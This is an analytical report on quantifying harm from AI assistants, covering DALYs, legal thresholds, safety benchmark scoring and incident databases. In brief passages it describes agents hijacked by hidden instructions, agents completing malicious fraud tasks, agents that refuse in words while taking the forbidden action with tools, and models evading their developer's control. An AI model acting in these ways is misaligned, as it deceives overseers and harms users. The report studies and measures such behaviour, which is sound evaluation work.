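The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as being dead. For the 2010 edition of the study, Joshua Salomon and colleagues asked roughly 30,000 people in several countries to compare pairs of hypothetical people and say which was healthier. The statistical model placed two conditions far apart when nearly everyone chose the same person, and close together when respondents split evenly. Further questions compared preventing deaths with preventing illnesses, and the answers fixed each condition's position between 0 and 1. The weights Salomon and colleagues published in 2015 for an episode of major depression are 0.145 if mild, 0.396 if moderate and 0.658 if severe.

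Suppose a woman dies at 40, when she could have expected to live another 45 years. Her death adds 45 DALYs. Six months of moderate depression, which has a disability weight of 0.396, adds 0.5 × 0.396 = 0.198 DALYs, so her death counts as much as 45 ÷ 0.198 ≈ 227 such episodes.

| Six-month episode | DALYs per case | Cases equal to one death at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.0725 | 621 |
| Moderate | 0.198 | 227 |
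| Severe | 0.329 | 137 |

The weights are uncertain. For moderate depression, Salomon and colleagues give a range from 0.267 to 0.531, which puts the number of cases between about 170 and 340. An evaluator should count only the episodes, or extra months of illness, that people would not have had under the default.

DALYs measure only loss of health. The student whom police handcuffed over a bag of crisps adds no DALYs unless the experience injured him or made him ill. A government's use of AI to silence its critics would score close to zero, as would a flood of fabricated evidence that left people unable to trust any court. The total also excludes harm to animals and ecosystems. Isolation has no weight either, which is a large gap for anyone evaluating companion apps. The man who stopped seeing his friends adds nothing to the total unless he becomes depressed or falls ill.

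### Objections to adding up health

Critics of DALYs, including Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord in 1999, have argued that the weights treat disabled people's lives as worth less. The measure counts the years a paralysed woman lives as partly lost, so saving her life averts fewer DALYs than saving a similar woman who is not paralysed. Defenders answer that the weights describe how healthy a person is, not how much she matters. That answer is reasonable when people use DALYs only to describe a population's health, but weaker when they use them to decide whom to protect. People with a disability also often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect they would in the same position, so the weights depend on whom the researchers ask.

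Another objection is that no number of minor harms should outweigh a death or extreme pain. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. His colleagues could free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many viewers there are. Alastair Norcross, who defends adding harms up, pointed out in 1997 that societies already trade lives for convenience. For example, a lower speed limit would prevent some deaths, but most people prefer shorter journeys.

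Scanlon's example is more persuasive for small annoyances than for depression, which can ruin a year of someone's life. The example matters for AI because AI products reach hundreds of millions of people. If an evaluator counts the frustration that Fearnley and colleagues include under psychological harm, and gives it even a tiny positive weight, an assistant that slightly annoys enough people will score worse than one that kills someone. The evaluator could set a minimum severity below which harms don't count, but then a harm just below the minimum would be ignored while a nearly identical one just above it counted in full.

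### Duration, reversibility and discounting

DALYs are proportional to duration, so ten people who are ill for a year add as many DALYs as one person who is ill for ten years, although many people would think the second case worse. A proportional measure still preserves much more information than a few broad classes do. HARM66+, for example, puts a harm that lasts two years in the same class as one that lasts nine.

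The total already reflects reversibility through duration, since a permanent harm lasts longer. If a moderate depression never lifted, a 40-year-old with 45 years to live would lose 0.396 × 45 ≈ 17.8 DALYs, which is 90 times the loss from a six-month episode. A separate penalty for irreversibility would count much of that loss twice. Some penalty may still be justified because an irreversible step prevents people from acting on what they learn later, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued about environmental decisions in 1974. If a city closes its youth clubs because teenagers prefer companion apps, and researchers find ten years later that the clubs kept teenagers well, the city may have neither the buildings nor the volunteers to reopen them.

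Discounting gives a harm less weight the later it occurs. At a yearly rate r, a harm t years from now counts as

present value = harm ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Early editions of the Global Burden of Disease study discounted future years of health at 3% a year and gave more weight to a year lived in young adulthood than to one in childhood or old age. The 2010 edition dropped both practices. At 3%, the 45 years the woman lost shrink to about 25, because most of them lie far in the future, while the six-month depression hardly changes. Her death then equals about 125 episodes instead of 227, so discounting gives more weight to preventing short illnesses relative to preventing early deaths.

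Over generations the effect is far larger. At 3%, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as 52, and 1,000 deaths two centuries from now count as fewer than three. Economists often build the rate from separate parts, using a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is a discount on welfare itself for coming later. In his 2006 review of climate change, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% to reflect the chance that humanity would not survive. With η = 1 and g = 1.3%, this gave a total rate of 1.4%. The growth term, ηg, makes sense for money, because $100 will matter less to richer descendants. But a death is no less bad because the victim is richer, so only δ seems relevant for harms to health. At 0.1% a year, the 1,000 deaths a century from now count as 905 deaths today.

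In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin gave a practical reason for discounting health. If a planner discounts a programme's costs but not the lives it saves, starting next year always looks better value than starting now, so the programme never starts. This is a good argument about when to spend money, but it doesn't show that later deaths matter less. Evaluators comparing harms over many decades could publish the undiscounted harm for each year, so that readers can apply whatever discount rate they accept.

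### Scales for injuries and software flaws

Other fields have built severity scales with narrower aims. The Abbreviated Injury Scale, which American doctors and engineers devised around 1970 to study car crashes, gives each injury a number from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Panels of experts set the levels, based mainly on the threat to life. The numbers are ordinal, and the scale covers only bodily injuries.

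Patients often have several injuries, so in 1974 Susan Baker and colleagues proposed the Injury Severity Score. It is the sum of the squares of the highest severity ratings in the three worst-injured regions of the body. Baker and colleagues used squares because death rates rose faster than the ratings did. But different combinations of injuries can produce the same score. Injuries rated 4 and 1 give a score of 17 (16 + 1), as do injuries rated 3, 2 and 2 (9 + 4 + 4). Trauma researchers have found that patients with the same score die at different rates depending on which ratings produced it.

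Security engineers grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a published procedure converts the answers into a score. For version 4, released in 2023, the designers sorted the millions of possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, then used experts' comparisons to order the groups by severity. Even with fixed questions, ratings can be inconsistent. Julia Wunder and colleagues found in 2024 that 68% of 59 users gave different severity ratings when they assessed the same flaws again.

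Like CVSS, most severity scales for AI grade the system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, drafted a scale for AI agents in 2025. The scale scores ten properties of an agent, including its autonomy and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combines their sum with a CVSS score. Adding the scores assumes that a step in autonomy matters as much as a step in memory. Eticas's severity scores, from 1 to 5, also grade a hazard. None of these scores measures how much worse off anyone is, so they can't replace DALYs, even for harms to health.

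### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and developers usually need to know only whether a harm is bad enough to require action, so they can set a threshold instead of building a full scale.

The EU AI Act calls an event a "serious incident" if an incident or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
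- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's threshold for a serious incident is low, since one death is enough, and its definition covers rights and the environment, which DALYs leave out. The definition also relies heavily on the word "serious". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, complains that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty to report serious incidents for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, and for some products from August 2028.

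California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evades the control of its developer or user.

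New York has adopted the same definition and numbers in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. The original Act set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier draft in California had also required harm to more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

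OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most capable models, sets a much higher threshold. To count as "severe harm", an outcome must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar range but gave the number of people only as "many individuals". OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is a rating of hazard because it describes what a model can do.

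OpenAI also sets a lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The figure of 50 counts only deaths, while the American laws also count serious injuries. However, OpenAI gives it as one example of a broader category.

Setting one threshold for people and another for money implies a rough exchange rate, even if the two harms are never compared directly. In California and New York, $1 billion for 50 people works out at $20 million for each death or serious injury. The two kinds of harm also aren't added together, so an incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold, while one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property would meet the first.

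These thresholds work differently for a harm spread over many people and years. Suppose ten million people use an assistant for ten years, and it causes 100,000 of them to have a six-month episode of moderate depression and 100 to die, one at a time, at about age 40. The depression accounts for 19,800 DALYs and the deaths for 4,500. The total of 24,300 DALYs is equivalent to 540 deaths at about age 40.

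| Threshold | People | Money | Single incident required? | Does the assistant's harm meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No figure | Each case needs an incident or malfunction | Possibly, case by case |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes | No |
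| Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Only if the depression counts as grave injury |

Each death could qualify under the EU definition, but someone would have to show that the system led to it and that ordinary pleasant conversation can be an "incident or malfunctioning". A study comparing users with non-users might show that there were about 100 extra deaths without identifying any of them. The Act also has a category of "widespread infringement" for conduct that harms people's collective interests. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the reporting duty for high-risk systems covers these infringements too. This category fits thin harms better, but it applies only if the conduct also breaks EU law protecting individuals, and an assistant can make people lonelier without breaking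 any such law.

The American definitions exclude the case for two separate reasons. No single incident killed or injured more than 50 people, and the assistant did none of the three things on the list. The definitions would still exclude the case if 10,000 people had died instead of 100, as long as the deaths happened separately. They would also exclude financial losses spread across many users. If the assistant's bad advice cost each user $200, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would have caused more than a tiny part of it.

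OpenAI's definition has no such restriction, so 100,000 cases of depression could in principle count. But when the company decides which capabilities to track most closely, it requires the resulting harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy exists. A slow rise in a treatable illness would not qualify. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a sensible way to prioritise pandemics and cyberattacks, though it excludes most cumulative harms because of how they develop, even when their total is large.

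### One index or a profile of separate harms

An evaluator who has measured several kinds of harm can combine the measurements into an index or publish them side by side as a profile. The United Nations chose an index in 1990, when it introduced the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The economist Amartya Sen initially doubted that one crude number was worth having. Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, persuaded him that only a single number could draw attention away from gross national product.

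An index of harm attracts attention, which is a good reason to want one. It also shows how a regulator weighed the harms, which she must do somehow when she has to approve or reject a product. A profile leaves each reader to apply unstated weights, which may change from one product to the next. An index also makes it harder for a developer to publicise one harm that fell while ignoring others that rose.

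But in an index, a reduction in one harm can hide an increase in another, and few readers check the weights. In 2010 the United Nations changed the formula of the Human Development Index, partly so that a high score in one area could not fully make up for a low score in another. Martin Ravallion then calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life far less in poor countries than in rich ones. The designers had chosen the formula for other reasons, and readers could not see this consequence in the rankings.

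The case for a profile is stronger for harms that have no common unit. To combine DALYs, wrongful arrests and lost languages in one index, researchers would need a number for how many wrongful arrests equal one lost language. No survey has established that number, whereas health researchers have thousands of answers about which of two people is healthier.

A profile can still support a decision if the evaluator works out which weights would change that decision. The two versions of the assistant differ by one death and 300 episodes of depression, so the second version did more harm only if a death is less bad than 300 episodes. For moderate episodes lasting six months, a death equals 227 episodes using the central DALY figure, so the second version is worse. At the lower end of the range for the disability weight, a death equals about 340 episodes, so the first version is worse. Discounting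 at 3% lowers the central figure to 125, which again makes the second version worse. A regulator may find it easier to judge whether a death is worse than 300 episodes of depression than to defend a weight of 0.396. If the second version also leaked 2,000 medical records, she can consider that separately.

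## Benchmarks and the path from a harm category to a score

An evaluator comparing two versions of an assistant before release can test only how each behaves, usually with a benchmark, because there are no deaths or illnesses to count yet. Several steps separate the resulting score from anything that happens to a person, and information is lost at each one, yet people often read the score as a measure of how much harm a system does.

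### From "suicide and self-harm" to a grade

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chat systems. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, version 1.0 has more than 24,000 prompts covering twelve hazard categories, including suicide and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test.

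The harm people fear under that heading is that someone injures or kills himself, but the benchmark's definition is about text. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, counts a response as a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. This defines a hazard, which is the term MLCommons itself uses. The definition does not depend on whether anyone reads the response, or on whether the reader would have hurt himself without it. Some harms, such as isolation, fall under none of the twelve categories, so the man who spent a year of evenings with his assistant would not show up in the results.

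Writers then turn the definition into prompts. If the private prompts were split evenly, each category would have 1,000. Each prompt is a single message, so the test cannot include a person in danger who mentions his plans only indirectly, after weeks of talking about sleep and money. Prompts with the same label can also have little in common. Yu and colleagues point out that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" include both practical planning and role-play. Kong, whose test for schoolchildren started from incident reports, told a language model to write requests with harmful intent and to leave out benign questions. The test therefore omits pupils who innocently ask for so much help that they learn nothing.

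The next step is to record the model's replies, which depend on the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models in different set-ups, using about 60,000 observations. One set-up, called map-reduce, splits an input into pieces, has the model process each piece, and merges the results. It produced one extra benchmark failure for every 14 cases, a rise of about seven percentage points over sending the model the whole input. The paper calls 14 the "number needed to harm", a medical term for side effects in patients, though the harm counted here is only a failed test item. Across all the set-ups, the software explained 0.5% of the variance in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

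Software also labels the replies. In AILuminate, a group of specially tuned safety models classifies them as violating or acceptable. Even a small error rate can distort the result when violations are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 replies are real violations, and the software catches 4 of them but also flags 1% of the acceptable replies. It reports 14 violations, 10 of them false alarms. If the developer then eliminates every real violation, the reported number falls only from 14 to 10.

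Judges also disagree about what is harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) has several language models rate the same medical answers. Gemma3-27B's social harm scores were 2.08 times the jury average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's informational harm scores were only 0.40 times the average. Using the jury's median limits the influence of any one judge, but it would not correct an error that most judges share. The results also depended on the questions. The jury flagged 13.4% of one model's answers to clinical cases from the MedQA benchmark as critical, but only 2.9% of its answers to questions from PubMedQA.

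Some benchmarks let the judge record doubt. AIR-Bench, whose categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, gives a refusal 1, an ambiguous response 0.5 and harmful compliance 0. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) runs five safety benchmarks on 26 small models and calculates, for each prompt, the share of models that scored 0.5. A high share may mean that the prompt itself is unclear. The paper then checks whether this share correlates with features of style rather than safety, such as rare vocabulary.

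Finally, MLCommons converts the share of violating replies into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from freely available models. Good means a violation rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference. If the reference has a rate of 4%, systems with rates of 2.5% and 5.5% both get Good, although the second rate is more than twice the first. If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 1.5%, the system at 2.5% would drop to Fair without having changed. Tracking a system over years therefore requires the rates as well as the grades. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers can see a poor result on self-harm separately from the overall grade.

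### Scoring what an agent does

An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, so it can cause harm without writing anything objectionable. AgentHarm, which researchers from Gray Swan AI, the British government and elsewhere published in 2024, gives agents simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes the scoring, which uses a separate rubric for each task. After the agent finishes, a judge model reads the task, the rubric and the agent's output, along with a record of the agent's actions if the rubric requires one. The judge then gives a harm score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Another judge checks every message for a refusal, because an agent may refuse only after using several tools.

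The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed, which isn't proportional to harm. Suppose a fraud task has three steps of equal weight: finding a victim's address, writing a misleading email and sending it. An agent that completes the first two steps but never sends the email scores 0.67, although the victim would have received nothing.

The score also combines an agent's willingness to do harm with its competence. If refused tasks score zero, then

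average harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × average score on tasks not refused

Suppose agent A refuses 60% of the tasks and scores 0.9 on the rest, while agent B refuses only 10% but is less competent and scores 0.4 on the rest. Both average 0.36. If the next version of B refuses just as often but scores 0.8 on the tasks it attempts, its average doubles to 0.72. The higher average fairly reflects the increased danger, but a reader might conclude that the developer had weakened the safeguards. Publishing the refusal rate beside the harm score avoids this confusion.

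An agent can also refuse a request in words while carrying out the forbidden action with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes a measure for this and notes that AgentHarm does not report how often a refusal and a harmful action occur together. It also compares scoring methods. AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, scores each task with fixed code, so the same actions always get the same score, but someone has to write separate code for every task. Agent-SafetyBench, which has 349 environments, uses a trained judge model instead.

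Good results in conversation do not guarantee good results for agents. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a joint exercise that tested two models as agents in several languages. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only suggestive. Agent benchmarks are also at an early stage. MLCommons (2026) has published draft maturity levels for them, starting at "research grade".

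Scoring actions removes one step between the test and the harm, because sending a fraudulent email is closer to causing a loss than describing such an email is. But the victims in the test are imaginary, so the score can't show how many real people would have believed the email or lost money.

### What reviews of benchmarks and measures found

Yu and colleagues looked for common weaknesses in AI safety benchmarks. They searched the main machine learning, natural language processing and AI ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and safety-related terms. After checking that each paper introduced a benchmark, they coded the papers in batches until no new patterns appeared. They reached that point at about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 as a check. One author coded each benchmark and another reviewed the coding.

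| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it does not cover | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Distinguishes levels and justifies them | 14 | 7% |

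Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards. Five test for problems known from other research, such as models failing on unfamiliar data. Only two are designed to discover risks that nobody anticipated.

The percentages are approximate. Coding until no new patterns appear is a good way to find out which kinds of benchmark exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the shares may differ in the field as a whole. Yu and colleagues also include fairness and privacy benchmarks, and they describe their counts as indicative. Still, the main findings are too lopsided for a moderate error to change them. A fixed set of prompts is also useful because, like a closed list of harms, it keeps results comparable from year to year.

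Rismani and colleagues examined individual measures instead of whole benchmarks. They collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and traced each measure from an attribute to a hazard to a harm. An attribute is an observable property of the system. An attribute outside its acceptable range is a hazard, which can lead to a harm, defined as an adverse experience in someone's life.

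Rismani and colleagues give the example of the HONEST score, which is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. The attribute is the harmfulness of the generated text, the hazard is that users encounter it, and the harm is damage to their well-being. The score measures only the attribute. To measure the harm, an evaluator would also need to know how many users saw such completions and how the completions affected them. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced.

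Only 213 of the measures, or 27%, came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Without a threshold, a developer can report that offensive completions fell from 4% to 3%, but nobody can tell whether 3% is acceptable. About a quarter of the measures covered interactions between users and outputs, while 57% concerned the model itself.

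None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. A few tracked energy use or carbon emissions during training and deployment, which suggests that measurement over time is easiest when the quantity can be metered in physical units. Many of the other measures could be repeated every year, but their creators don't explain what change would be concerning. The review covers papers only up to the time when chatbots were becoming widespread, so newer measures may do better.

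### Correcting a failure rate for exposure

A benchmark gives each category as many prompts as its designers choose, whereas real users ask about some subjects far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They illustrate it with AIR-Bench refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and with query shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The main table in their paper contains a mistake. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a calibrated frequency of 0.0115, and sexual content a refusal rate of 0.848 and a frequency of 0.0012. From those refusal rates, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. The appendix assigns the two refusal rates the other way round, and its results fit the formula,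 so the main table evidently swaps the values. The corrected figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model's failure rate is about nine times as high on sexual content as on self-harm, but its expected number of failures is about 1,000 times as high. Self-harm is still the larger problem if one bad reply about it is more than 1,000 times as bad as one about sexual content.

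Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but not for a total across categories. Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85% of prompts in these four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refuses 83%. Yet the formula gives Opus about 20,000 failures per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Opus refuses fewer sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

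These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, lists AIR-Bench scores of 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Grok 4. The query shares are also uncertain, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of users.

Another problem is that the formula applies the failure rate on benchmark prompts to all real queries in the category. Benchmark prompts are deliberately dangerous, while many real messages about violence concern films or the news, so the model may behave quite differently on them. The evaluator could fix this by scoring the model's replies to a sample of real messages. Refusal can also be the wrong response, but the formula counts "I can't help with that" as a success even if the user has just disclosed a suicide attempt.

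Yu and colleagues extend the calculation from failures to money, using copyright as an example. They estimate how much a platform with 1,000 daily users might have to pay in a year:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright prompts (GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench) | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that attempt to bypass safeguards | 1% |
| Share of failures that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
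| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000, which they round to the order of $10,000. Only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark. The 1% covers attempts of every kind because no estimate exists for those involving copyright.

The damages figure also makes the estimate too low. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary mean, which rare, enormous awards raise well above the median. If awards follow the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that Yu and colleagues use, the mean is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is nearer $180,000. They reasonably present the estimate as an illustration, but one choice outside the benchmark can easily outweigh a large improvement in the score. The estimate also measures the platform's liability rather than the loss to writers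 and artists, most of whom never sue.

### Harm per conversation and total harm

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to apply their recommendations. It tests how assistants respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Some prompts disclose a problem directly, while others hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several turns. The prevalence of each problem comes from a national survey of high school students. Severity comes from a clinical scale with four levels, which experts converted to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

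A language model graded the replies with a scale for therapists who treat young people. The scale covers five skills, including building trust and responding to what the young person says. The grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%.

For each model and problem, they calculate a "potential-harm burden":

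conversations per month = teenagers who seek mental health advice from AI × conversations each × platform's reach × prevalence of the problem

burden = conversations per month × average of (severity × shortfall in skill)

The estimate starts from 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental health advice. The next table shows the published results for suicide attempts that caused injury. The last two columns are derived from these results and assume that the published "monthly interactions" include only those with an inadequate reply.

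| Model | Platform's reach | Inadequate replies | Inadequate replies per month | Burden | All conversations per month | Burden per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 369,600 | 43 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 144,300 | 53 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 18,400 | 65 |

The Gemini row is inconsistent, because a reach of 10% would give about 6,100 inadequate replies a month, not 14,000. A reach of 23% would give almost exactly 14,000, and 23% is Gemini's figure in the Pew Research Center survey that Yu and colleagues cite. The 10% is therefore probably a misprint, and the assumption about the "monthly interactions" column is probably right.

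The other two models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5, give inadequate replies equally often, yet the published burden of gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that of claude-sonnet-5 because its reach is about 20 times as large. Its burden per conversation is about a third lower. The burdens per conversation can differ when the rates are equal because the rate doesn't measure how far each reply falls short or how serious the case was. Of the three models, gpt-5.6-sol has the lowest burden per conversation and the highest total burden.

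The figure an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A school choosing an assistant for its pupils should compare harm per conversation, since the number of pupils will be the same either way. A health ministry deciding which company to inspect first should look at total harm, because a small improvement to a popular product can help more teenagers than a large improvement to a little-used one.

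The total burden compares each reply with an ideal one, so it does not measure counterfactual harm, meaning the harm that would be avoided if a product were withdrawn. That depends on what users would do instead. If every teenager who uses gpt-5.6-sol for this purpose moved to claude-sonnet-5 and the rates stayed the same, the burden of those conversations would rise from 15,900 to about 24,000. It would fall if they talked to a good counsellor instead, and the effect is unknown if they told nobody.

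Harm per conversation can also mislead when a product changes how much people use it. Suppose a new version halves the harm per conversation but users talk to it three times as often. Each user then suffers 50% more harm. For long-term evaluation, harm per user per year is often the better figure, because it reflects how much each person uses the product but doesn't rise just because the product gains customers. An evaluator who calculated it by adding up scores for single conversations would still miss cumulative harm.

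Yu and colleagues state that their indicator does not estimate the number of teenagers harmed or any clinical outcome. The reach figures are also a weak point because they describe how many teenagers use each chatbot for any purpose, and those who want to talk about a suicide attempt may choose a different chatbot.

### What benchmarks can still do

Evaluators can run benchmarks earlier and more often than studies of users. They can test a model on thousands of prompts before anyone outside the company has used it, and can repeat the test after every update. By the time a year-long study of users ends, the developer may have replaced the model.

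Comparisons between versions can also be more accurate than the scores. The judge that flags 1% of acceptable replies adds about 10 false alarms to each version's result, so the measured difference of 4 (14 versus 10) is still close to the real improvement of 5. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, which may not be true if the model's writing style changes.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) develops this kind of comparison for cases with no suitable labelled test. Its example is a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models and repeat the choice whenever the models or their safeguards change. The method reports differences between the candidates along with their uncertainty. This can help the agency pick the safer candidate, though both could still be unsafe. The paper adds that such a comparison does not prove construct validity.

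Researchers can also keep a benchmark from going out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to AIR-Bench, adds new risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Scores differ widely between models, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those two scores are useful evidence about the filtered services, but not about what the models would do without the filters. A filter that blocked every message would also score 1.00 on a test made up entirely of harmful requests.

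These advantages make benchmarks good at detecting that something has changed. To learn whether a better score also means less harm, researchers have to compare scores with real outcomes, as they have done for car safety. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars and awarded them stars since 1997. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with injuries in real two-car collisions in Sweden. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

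No comparable study of AI safety benchmarks appears to exist. The reviews by Yu and by Rismani describe none. *No-Harm-Jury* comes only slightly closer, citing a finding that models with strong medical knowledge scores can still give advice that could cause severe harm. To run such a study, researchers would record the benchmark scores of several assistants at release, then follow similar groups of users and measure the corresponding harm in each.

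The study would be harder for assistants than for cars. Developers update assistants while people are using them, and users choose their assistants for reasons that may be related to their health. With only ten assistants, the correlation between score and harm would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Developers are also less likely to release models that score badly, so the assistants on the market may have similar scores, which would hide a relationship even if the benchmark were valid. Including openly available models would help, because they tend to vary more.

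## Records of AI incidents

Incident records describe cases in which an AI system seems to have harmed someone. They are more direct evidence of harm than benchmark results, which evaluators can collect before a product has hurt anyone. But most public records depend on journalists, who hear about some harms far more often than others, and the people who keep the records disagree about what counts as an incident.

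### Definitions of an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the kinds of harm on its closed list, such as harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. Three other definitions build on this one:

- A serious incident leads to a death or to serious harm of one of these kinds. For infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible.
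- A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.
- A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards.

Health includes mental health, and the OECD notes that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. In principle, then, the definition could cover the man who spent his evenings with his AI assistant for a year, if his isolation made him ill.

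Hoffmann and Frase (2023) make a similar distinction in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They call harm that happened a "harm event", and harm that nearly happened or could reasonably have happened a "harm issue". They also separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as invasion of privacy. To record either, a coder must identify the harm, the person or thing harmed, the AI system, and a link between the system and the harm, though the system need not be the only cause.

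The editors of the AI Incident Database count an alleged "near harm" as an incident (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). For example, they list Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, while the OECD classes a near miss of this kind as only a hazard and CSET classes it as a harm issue.

### How three databases collect cases

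| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Press, legal allegations, other public disclosures | Press, research, legal and other reports | International news outlets |
| Who selects cases | Editors | Editors | Language models |
| Unit of counting | An incident, with any number of reports attached | An incident or issue | A group of similar news events |
| Harm fields | Added later for some incidents, for example with CSET's scheme | Nine types of harm, each actual or potential | Type of harm, severity, who was affected |
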